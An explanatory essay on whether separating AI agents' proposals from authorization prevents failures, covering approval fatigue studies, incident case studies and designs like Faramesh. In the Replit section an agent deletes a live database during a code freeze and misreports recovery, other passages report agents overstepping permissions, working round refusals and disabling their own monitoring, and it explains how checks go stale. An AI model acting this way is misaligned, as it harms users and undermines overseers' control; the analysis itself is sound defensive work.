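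Approval requests that are hard to understand cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request did not tell the user what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves all the code inside the script. The number of requests is part of the problem, since a reviewer with unlimited time could read the script, but a better description of the command's effects would help however many requests there were.

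### Approval fatigue and the off switch

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons, and found that 15 of the 21 products ask for approval while the agent is working. One instruction to reorganize a program's login system can produce dozens of requests, and users become "OK-button machines". No mechanism in the survey gave strong protection without demanding much of the user's attention.

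Wang and colleagues argue that people are still necessary, partly because only the user knows some of what matters. An agent cannot tell from the request "fix this bug" which files its user would hate to lose. They also thought it showed practical wisdom that none of the 21 products relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intentions. They wrote this in April 2026, and Anthropic made such a check its default four months later. The survey is a good guide to what products did at the time, but it contains no user study, so its account of fatigue relies on other research, including work on browser security warnings.

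People who tire of approving requests can also turn them off. In 80 of the 290 file incidents, the user had let the agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that users do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

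When one person switches off approval requests, the check disappears all at once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising steadily to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. This steady average may hide sudden changes by individual users.

Anthropic interprets the rise as steadily growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary. Someone in that position might stop refusing requests without trusting the agent any more than before.

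Experienced users still supervise the agent. They interrupt it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many now watch and step in instead of approving actions in advance. This may work well when a long task drifts in the wrong direction, but it can't replace advance approval for actions that take effect instantly, such as a deletion, because the user has no chance to interrupt them.

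### A game in which players expected threats

People can do much better than 13.6% when they are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses a browser game in which the player approves or denies an AI agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything.

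Threats were far easier to expect in the game than they are at work. Players knew that some commands were malicious, and about 34% of all commands were. Anthropic's testers met only one threat in a whole session, without warning. Bainbridge described the difficulty of watching for rare events, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. The commands, participants and rules also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rarity.

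Players were alert to threats, but they also blocked many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Players refused a routine command to clear out old build files nearly half the time. So many false alarms would be intolerable in ordinary work, where threats are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who blocks one safe command in five will stop about 200 harmless commands for every dangerous one, which will soon give the reviewer a good reason to stop blocking commands.

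Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading a file of passwords. The threat they missed most often was a request to run the project's own "analyze" script, which 65% of them approved. The agent's log, just above the request, showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

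In the game, players missed fewer threats over the first few commands, as they got used to the task, and more towards the end of a run. Fatigue might explain the rise, but the average run lasted only about ten decisions, and players may instead have rushed as the clock ran down. Players did not stop catching threats altogether at any point in the run.

### A check that was weak from the start

People approve actions they shouldn't even when there are only a few requests, which suggests that volume is not the main problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional software background each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action separately approved about 40% of those seven.

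Fewer requests did not help either. Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions that the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Participants mostly chose to be asked, and then said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

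The result makes it hard to blame volume alone for careless approvals, but it does not show that fewer requests make people careless, because the groups also differed in other ways. Yan's participants also blocked slightly more when they approved each action themselves than an automated reviewer did, so the huge gap between people and software in Anthropic's experiment does not hold everywhere.

The measurements are consistent with human approval being a weak check from the start and getting weaker with repetition. Nobody has yet observed the jump that Romanchuk and Bondar predict, or run the right test for it. An experimenter would have to raise and then lower the rate of decisions, as in a load test on a server, while keeping the mix of actions the same and recording each reviewer's results separately. The jump might well appear when people review work that takes a minimum time to understand,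 such as a complicated code change, even though it has not appeared when they approve single commands.

The low starting point matters as much to the wider claim about scale as the shape of the decline. If Anthropic's figures held in ordinary use and agents proposed 100 dangerous commands, all 100 would take effect in a system with no approval step, 83 with a fresh approver, and 95 with an approver who had already answered 50 requests. Under that claim, the gap between separated and merged systems should widen with scale, but with a human approver of this quality it starts small, at 17 commands, and shrinks to 5.

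## What do accidents show where nothing checked an action before it took effect?

Even a weak approver stops some dangerous actions. But in some accidents, nothing checked the harmful action just before it took effect, or the check tested the wrong thing. Investigators and companies have described several of these accidents in enough detail to show what proposed the action, what permitted it and how fast the damage grew.

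### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order (the parent order) and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller child orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings on what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of them.

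The trouble started with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012, when Knight's engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, they reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code to them.

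On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal to stop. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions.

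In one attempted repair, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made things worse because flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had several controls on orders before they reached SMARS, its order router, but almost none on the orders SMARS sent out. SMARS sent millions of child orders to market for 212 legitimate parent orders, and no control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information.

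Knight's unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced the limit. Staff could see the positions growing through a monitoring tool, but it did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a limit that blocked further orders would have stopped the router almost immediately.

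Trades went out at nearly 1,500 a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one. But someone could have checked the deployment beforehand, and the SEC found that "a simple double-check" could have averted the whole event. Staff also had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

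### Amazon S3, February 2017

A program produced the harmful orders in Knight's case, but a person's command started the outage of S3, the AWS service that stores files for websites and other software. On 28 February 2017 an engineer investigating a slow billing system ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer was authorized and followed an established procedure but entered one input incorrectly, so the command removed more servers than intended.

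Two essential subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. One held the index of every stored object in the region, and the other allocated space for new ones. S3 could not serve requests in that region while they restarted. Customers could begin retrieving files again after almost three hours, and S3 was back to normal after four and a quarter hours. For the first two hours, AWS could not update its public status page because the software that updates it depended on S3.

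As with the company card in the earlier example, AWS had given the engineer general permission, and nobody else approved this particular removal. A second engineer might have spotted the typing error, but only if they knew which servers the command would remove and how many each subsystem could spare. AWS instead changed the tool, which now removes capacity more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum. This check applies whoever types the command and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

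S3 also had a breaking point. AWS had designed its subsystems to lose significant capacity with little or no effect on customers, so a smaller mistake might have gone unnoticed. Growth made the outage longer, because AWS had not fully restarted these subsystems in its larger regions for many years and the restart took longer than expected. But the tool would have lacked the same limit in a smaller system.

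### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's failure shows that having a separate check is not enough. The company sells Falcon, security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. Its engineers write rules for recognizing attacks, and a program called the Content Validator checks the rules before CrowdStrike sends them to customers' machines. On 19 July 2024 the validator passed a rule that crashed Windows.

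CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that was defined with 21 inputs, although the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The validator used the same definition, so it also checked rules on the basis of 21 inputs. Earlier rules and all 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value, the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and the machine crashed.

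CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the rule sent more than 8 million Windows machines into reboot loops. Over those 78 minutes, that is an average of more than 100,000 machines a minute. Withdrawing the rule protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the others, and it took ten days for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online.

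The engineers proposed the rule and the validator authorized it, so the two roles were separate, but both steps depended on the same false assumption. The validator checked the rule against a description of the software, not the software itself, like the doctor who reads only an AI system's summary. Loading the rule on one real machine would have exposed the fault.

CrowdStrike already tested new versions of its software on its own staff's machines, then on early adopters', and let customers stay a version or two behind. It skipped these steps for rules because it treated them as configuration data, not code, although a bad rule could also crash a machine. The company has since begun testing every rule on the real software and releasing each update to a small group of machines first. It has also added a check for missing inputs that runs on customers' machines.

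### The Replit database, July 2025

Replit is an online service whose AI agent builds software from a user's instructions. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, had been using it for nine days when the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to SaaStr, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit's software did not enforce it. The agent also had direct access to the live data, since Replit used a single database for both development and customers. It therefore proposed the deletion and carried it out with no step in between that could have blocked it.

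The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by hand, as Fortune (2025) reported. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, however, 40% of the file-damage reports with known outcomes describe losses that the user could not fully undo.

The UT Austin slides list approval of the exact database change among the controls missing that day. Lemkin might still have approved the change, because SaaStr admits it "never thought" that the development database and the live one were the same, and someone who believes a command affects only a test copy has little reason to refuse it.

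Replit's main repair avoids this problem by giving each project separate development and live databases and restricting the agent to the development database by default. The company also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. A software rule that rejected every change during a freeze would have enforced it, whether or not Lemkin and the agent were right about the databases.

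### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

AWS customers use Cost Explorer to track their spending. It failed in one region in mainland China in December 2025, and there are two accounts of why.

The first account comes from four people who spoke to the Financial Times. As GeekWire summarizes it, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder, the newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

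Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited and says it received no customer inquiries about it. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company adds that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". (The outage was certainly minor beside the AWS failure of October 2025, which disrupted services such as Snapchat and which Amazon attributed to a bug in its automation software.)

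TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. But the two sides disagree mostly about blame. In both accounts, permissions were too broad and the change went ahead without an effective check. Amazon's remedies include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which adds a separate authorizer.

Amazon is right that this kind of failure can happen without AI, as its S3 outage showed, but the agent is still relevant. The S3 engineer meant to remove a few servers and mistyped, whereas Kiro, if the newspaper's sources are right, chose deletion as the solution. A confirmation request that displays the number of servers might catch the typo, but a reviewer would have to disagree with Kiro's plan to stop the deletion.

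Limits on agents' permissions also matter because agents can misjudge what they are allowed to do. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Sudden harm without rising pressure

None of the five accidents involved a system that coped with growing pressure until it reached a limit. Knight's router failed on 212 orders, very few for a firm of its size. AWS was doing routine maintenance, CrowdStrike was sending a routine update, and at Replit one agent was working for one customer. The S3 subsystems had a breaking point, but a typing error pushed them past it in a single step.

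The accidents are therefore poor evidence that merging suggestion and authorization makes a system break suddenly at scale. They better support the simpler claim that an action with a wide reach can do enormous damage before anyone can respond, and scale increases that reach. Suppose one update in 10,000 crashes every machine that receives it. The average number of crashed machines per update is then 0.01 for a company with 100 machines and 800 for a company with 8 million. The average harm grows in proportion to the company's size, but all of it comes from the one update in 10,000 that crashes every machine.

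A check before execution can prevent an accident only if it examines the property that makes the action dangerous. At Knight this was the total number of shares ordered, at S3 the capacity that would remain after servers were removed, and at CrowdStrike the rule's behavior on a real machine. Requiring a manager to approve the order, command or rule would have added a separate authorizer, but would not necessarily have revealed any of these.

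### What accident reports leave out

Similar arrangements often do no harm, and then hardly anyone hears of them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval requests for their coding agents, on machines with credentials that could reach live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just made and intended to rebuild, but the company's controls would not have distinguished them from vital ones. Because the company lost nothing, it did not record a security incident, so a researcher who collects accidents would find Replit's deletion but not these two.

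The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011, more than a year before the disaster. SMARS generally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so it must have sent vast numbers of orders without the missing check and without ruining Knight. Knight did have a milder failure in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

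Hindsight also makes it too easy to select one cause. The SEC's order lists several missed opportunities at Knight. Nobody retested Power Peg in 2005, reviewed the deployment or acted on the emails, and the firm had no clear rule for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Any of these could serve as the explanation. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The order concentrates on missing controls partly because that rule requires brokers to have them. Perrow might have stressed instead how quickly a fault in one server reached the whole market.

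Companies have their own reasons to prefer one cause to another. In March 2026 Amazon held a meeting about a run of outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, that outage happened even though the tool only made a suggestion and a person decided whether to act on it.

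News reports can name the wrong cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared 253 records of AI agent incidents with the most detailed sources available. It corrected 76, usually on a number, a date or the name of a model, and found two that conflicted with their sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

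Even perfectly accurate accident reports would not give a failure rate, because nobody counts the systems that did not fail. Suppose 1,000 companies require approval for every action and 10 of them have an accident, while 100,000 companies do not require it and 90 of them have one. The accident rate is then 1% among companies that require approval and 0.09% among those that do not, even though nine in ten accidents happen at companies without the requirement.

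*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records of events involving AI agents. Among those in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of the records for systems that needed approval involved actual harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous systems. These are shares of published records, not of deployed systems, so the difference is not strong evidence that requiring approval prevents harm.

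Much of the gap may come from how the records reached the public. Security researchers often report a weakness before it hurts anyone, and only 5 of the 285 records from such disclosures and demonstrations involved actual harm. The other 202 records covered real attacks, attempted attacks and failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved actual harm. Two of these 202 records were in the approval group, and 33 were in the fully autonomous group. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that their figures do not identify an effect of autonomy. To find one, they would need to know how many systems of each type were in use and compare systems that were otherwise alike.

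### Tests with and without a check

No published study appears to have compared how systems with and without a separate authorization step fail as pressure rises. The nearest is the work of Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt reported incidents offline to test whether the reported cause really produces the harm. For each one they made two versions, identical except that the second lacked the hazard. They then ran AI agents in both and calculated

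effect of the hazard = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

In 108 replications built from 96 incidents, agents based on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of those without it.

In the Replit replication, an agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the program's tests use the live database. Agents wiped live records in about half the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived in all 15 sessions. With only 15 sessions, the true rate of harm with a temporary database could still be as high as about 20%, but that is well below half. The experiment supports the view that the shared database was dangerous, but it cannot establish exactly what happened to Lemkin. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty.

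Wang and colleagues also tested defences, and none of the five models caused harm when the user had to confirm an action. This is the most direct evidence that a separate authorization step can prevent the kind of damage seen in these accidents. But it is probably close to the best case, because in Anthropic's experiment, real people with the same power to refuse approved most of the dangerous commands. The replications also measured only whether harm occurred, and the load did not increase, so we cannot tell from them whether an authorizer would make a large system fail more gradually.

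Another defence worked without an authorizer. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Wang and colleagues therefore added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would erase the live database. The agent still decided alone, but it now had the information a good authorizer would have needed. Harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%.

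## Is it enough to separate the proposer from the authorizer?

In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, no agent caused harm when a user had to confirm the action. A person cannot confirm every action of a large group of agents, so some designers use a program with fixed rules instead. Neither fatigue nor an agent's persuasive explanation affects such a program. But the facts it checked may change before the action runs, and a single mistake may affect both the proposer and the authorizer.

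### How Faramesh issues a permit

In Faramesh, the software that Fatmi describes, an action goes through three steps. An agent first proposes it, for example "Deploy the payments service to production." Agents can word the same action in many ways, so the software translates each proposal into a standard form with fixed fields, such as the operation and its target. An agent that writes "release" instead of "deploy" gets the same decision.

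The authorizer then applies a function with three inputs, which are the standardized action A, the current policy P and the current state of the system S:

B(A, P, S) = permit, defer or deny.

The state includes facts such as how much the agent has already spent. The same three inputs always produce the same answer. "Defer" holds the action until something changes, such as a person approving it. If the authorizer crashes, runs out of time or has no policy to apply, the action does not run, so the design fails closed. In this design, the code freeze that Jason Lemkin could only type into a conversation with Replit's agent would be a rule in P.

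In the last step, the tool that performs the action requires a permit, a signed record that names one action and can include an expiry time. An agent that calls the tool directly has no permit, so the call fails.

Fatmi tested a prototype on a single Apple computer. The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 10. All 10,000 direct calls to a tool failed, as did all 50,000 attempts to use a permit from an outdated version of the policy. When 64 workers submitted the same action a total of a million times, it never ran twice. In a separate count, about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit even in normal operation, which Fatmi attributes to faults and malformed requests that the test program was designed to introduce.

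These results are good evidence that the authorizer would be hard for agents to bypass and would rarely slow them down noticeably. We can infer little from them about how a large system built this way would fail. Fatmi did not test whether the policies were right or whether agents completed their tasks, and the design relies on every tool following the authorizer's decisions.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, divides the work further. One layer proposes an action, another decides, a third issues a permit, and a checkpoint verifies the permit before the target system acts. Goujon, an architect at IBM France, reports no measurements but lists the conditions that the design's guarantees depend on. Every path to an action must have a working checkpoint, the keys that sign permits must not have been stolen, and the action that runs must be identical to the one the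 checkpoint verified.

Even an identical action can have a different effect if the system has changed since the check. That happened at AWS in October 2025.

### The race that emptied an address record

To connect to the DynamoDB database service, a program first has to look up the service's name in DNS, which returns the network addresses of load balancers. These machines distribute requests among servers. A service this large has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and software constantly updates them as load balancers fail or new ones are added.

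AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two separate components that shared this work in its Northern Virginia region. The Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor applied the plans to the address records. To make the service more reliable, AWS had split the work between these components and ran three independent Enactors in different groups of data centres.

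Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the records one by one, which was normally quick. It waited and tried again if another Enactor was updating the same record.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The table shows what happened to the main DynamoDB record, with invented plan numbers:

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in the main record |
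|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 and starts to apply it | – | 109 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying other records while the Planner writes plans 111 to 150 | – | 109 |
| 3 | Still retrying | Checks that plan 150 is newer and applies it to every record | 150 |
| 4 | Reaches the main record and writes plan 110 over plan 150 | Starts to clean up very old plans | 110 |
| 5 | – | Deletes plan 110 because it is 40 plans out of date | none |

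Deleting the plan removed every address from the main record. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in the region got no address and could not open a new connection. The automation could not repair the record because none of the three Enactors could apply a new plan once the active one was missing. Engineers traced the problem to DNS at 12:38 a.m. and restored all the records by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, as their computers discarded the old DNS answers.

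The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran. By step 4 it was stale because a newer plan was already in place, but the Enactor did not check again. The clean-up had a similar weakness, since it selected plans for deletion by age without checking whether a record was still using them.

This outage shows that separating roles is not enough to make a system fail gradually. One component proposed changes and another decided whether to apply them, yet the service went from normal to unreachable in a single step. Having three Enactors did not help, because they all worked on the same records, and the race could not have happened with only one.

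The AWS outage is a weaker counterexample to designs like Faramesh. AWS separated proposing from the other two roles, but each Enactor both authorized a plan and executed it. The authorization also checked only the plan's age. A more thorough check, such as a rule that no record may lose all its addresses, could have stopped the outage at step 5 if AWS had also applied it to the clean-up. AWS does not mention a surge in customer traffic beforehand in its account, so the outage does not show how a separated system responds to growing load.

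### The collapse after the repair

Restoring the address records did not end the disruption. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, has a manager that keeps a lease on each physical server. The manager renews each lease by checking the server's state every few minutes, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, leases slowly ran out. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

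When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the manager tried to renew the leases across its whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another to the queue. This was a metastable failure, because the manager made no further progress even though the database was working again. AWS had no established procedure for it. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. Every server had a lease by 5:28.

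The next component then fell behind on a large backlog of network settings, which each new virtual machine needs. From 6:21, new machines started but could not connect to the network properly, and the delays lasted until 10:36.

This caused errors in a separate system that checks the health of load balancers and the machines behind them. The system tested new machines before their settings had arrived, so working machines alternately failed and passed, and it repeatedly removed them from service and put them back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which led the software to take whole groups of working load balancers out of use. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off this automatic removal. AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the event, fourteen and a half hours after it began and nearly twelve hours after engineers had repaired the address records.

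The stale check explains only the beginning of this sequence. The lease manager would have collapsed the same way after any outage that let as many leases expire, whoever had approved the address plan. A separate decision-maker can also spread a failure, as the health checker did. It could take machines out of service, but its test could not distinguish a broken machine from one waiting for its settings.

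AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can lose when health checks fail, which works even if the health checker is wrong.

### Why a correct check is no guarantee

Computer security researchers have long studied the gap between "time of check" and "time of use". In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves a general result about this problem for systems that authorize AI agents' actions.

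The proof uses a few definitions. Let s be the state of the system, meaning everything that affects whether an action is allowed, and let a be an action. The function Adm(s, a) is true if a is allowed in state s. The decision function D(s, a) answers allow, refuse or escalate, and it never allows an action that is forbidden in the state it examines. Fernandez then compares two kinds of system:

- In a split system, deciding and executing are separate steps. The system decides in state s and executes in a state s*, which may be different.
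- In an atomic system, deciding and executing are one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between.

The theorem states that an atomic system executes an action only in a state where it is allowed, and that no split system can guarantee this. To prove the second part, Fernandez needs only one sequence of events in which a split system goes wrong:

1. An agent asks to write to a file. Nobody has locked the file and the agent is within its storage quota, so D answers allow.
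2. Another agent locks the file.
3. The system has a recorded answer of allow, so it writes to the locked file.

D's answer was right for the state it checked. A stricter or more detailed rule would not help, because D would apply it to the same state. Checking again just before the write would shorten the gap, but the lock could still arrive between the second check and the write. In an atomic system, either the write finishes before the lock arrives or the lock blocks it.

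The theorem assumes that other agents or people can change the state at any moment, including between the decision and the execution, and that the authorizer cannot prevent or foresee these changes. It also assumes that the system would allow at least one action and that some change would make an action forbidden. If only one thing can happen at a time, there is no gap between the decision and the execution, and the theorem does not apply.

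The last assumption is slightly too weak as written, because the allowed and forbidden actions could be different. If agents may always read files and may never delete them, the assumption holds, but a split system never makes a mistake because no decision can go out of date. The proof works if a change makes an allowed action forbidden, as in the earlier file example. Most real permissions meet this condition, since they depend on balances, quotas or other people's decisions.

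A lack of guarantee does not mean frequent failure. Fernandez notes that if interfering changes happen only with some probability, a split system still offers protection most of the time. How much depends on how long an approved action waits. Take the simple queue from earlier, with a capacity of 100 requests a second, and suppose that the system checks each write as it joins the queue. If someone locks the file in question once every 100 seconds on average, the chance that a lock arrives before the write is finished is 0.01/(0.01 + capacity − load):

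| Load (writes a second) | Average time from check to completion | Approvals that go stale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 0.02% |
| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 0.1% |
| 99 | 1 second | 1% |
| 99.9 | 10 seconds | 9% |

About one approval in 5,000 goes stale at half load, compared with one in 11 near capacity. The rules don't change and the authorizer makes no mistakes, but its approvals become less reliable because the part that executes them is falling behind. Pressure can therefore weaken a separated system in a way that testing the authorizer alone would not reveal.

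The increase is steep but smooth, like the delay in the queue. Stale approvals cause an abrupt failure only if something else magnifies the damage. At AWS, a single stale check was enough because so many services depended on the one record it affected.

### Why asking a person moves the problem

When the rules cannot settle a case, an authorizer can escalate it to a person. The state can change while the request waits, so an approved action may run in a state different from the one described in the request.

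A careful approver would therefore check the current state instead of relying on the description. But there is again a gap between the approver's decision and the execution. Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee only if the final decision and the execution are a single indivisible step. The same applies if the approver passes the request on to a manager.

People also take much longer than software to approve a request. If something relevant changes once an hour on average, a request that waits 20 minutes for approval has about a 28% chance of being out of date by the time it is approved. For a wait of five milliseconds, the chance is about 1 in 700,000.

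Faramesh deals with most of this delay. A person's approval becomes part of the state S, and the authorizer then evaluates the action again, so approval alone does not permit the action. If an invoice becomes invalid at noon and a manager approves it at one o'clock, the second evaluation can still deny the payment, as long as S includes the invoice's status.

A short gap remains between that evaluation and the action. An expiry time limits how old a permit can be, but like AWS's check, it does not detect whether anything has changed. A permit valid for a minute remains valid even if someone locks the file after one second. Fatmi also records a digital fingerprint of the state in each permit, so that a tool can reject the permit if the fingerprint no longer matches. This is a better test, but Fatmi concedes that eliminating such races entirely would require locking the state of the whole system,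 which conflicts with a design in which agents do not wait for each other.

### Separate roles with one final step

Fernandez's theorem concerns when the check happens and does not require the same person or program to propose, authorize and execute. Fernandez's conclusion that no system that "separates evaluation from execution" can give the guarantee is therefore not an argument against separating suggestion from authorization, although it can sound like one.

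In the earlier example of a clerk and a manager, the clerk drafts a payment of £4,000 and the manager approves it. The firm's payment software could then do the following as one indivisible operation:

1. Lock the invoice and the firm's account so that nobody else can change them.
2. Confirm that the manager has approved this payment, that the invoice is still valid and that the account holds enough money.
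3. Record the payment and release the locks.

The clerk still cannot approve the payment, and the manager does not have to be present when it goes through. The software refuses to pay if the supplier cancels the invoice before the first step, while a later cancellation has to wait until the payment is complete. Fernandez explicitly allows for this arrangement, in which a separate policy program supplies the rule and an atomic layer around it combines the decision with the change.

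The check has to be inside the indivisible operation. AWS's Enactors already updated each address record in a transaction, a database operation that either happens completely or not at all, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of two plans in one record. But they checked the plan's age earlier, outside the transaction. If the transaction had included a check that the plan was newer than the one in the record, the slow Enactor's write would have failed at step 4, and the clean-up would have deleted a plan that the main record was not using.

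Locks make other work wait, so engineers often use version numbers instead. The authorizer records that it examined version 12 of a file, and the storage system writes the change only if the file is still at version 12, checking and writing in one step. Other work can continue while the authorizer decides, but if the file has changed, the agent must ask again. When many agents try to change the same file, their repeated requests add to the authorizer's load at a busy time.

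Neither method works for facts that the system does not control. The firm can lock its own invoice record, but it cannot stop the supplier from closing a bank account. Fernandez describes a milder form of this problem in Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across many machines. Kubernetes closely couples its check with the creation of a single new object, but the object may also count towards a quota shared with many others, and that quota can change after the check. Fernandez therefore classes Kubernetes as only partially atomic.

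Several widely used permission systems, including AWS's, fall into the split category. Fernandez, who designed the Agent Control Protocol, classifies it as atomic. The classification identifies where a stale approval is possible, but not how often one causes harm. For a company whose permissions change once a month, stale approvals may hardly matter.

An indivisible step also enforces only the rule it contains. If AWS's Planner had written a new plan with no addresses, the age check would have accepted it even inside the transaction.

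### Separate parts under shared control

Two components may not make two independent decisions, even if the final step is atomic. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), Wu, Wang and Zhang of Havenlon, a Chinese security company, offer a way to count the independent decisions. Their method is an analysis of designs, not an experiment.

In this method, the analyst first groups components into trust domains. Components belong to the same domain if they share an administrator, an update system, a key owner or anything else that would let one party control them all. The analyst then lists every way an action could happen, including through software updates, password recovery and maintenance modes, and notes which domains have to take part in each. The smallest sets of domains on this list can each make the action happen without anyone else's agreement.

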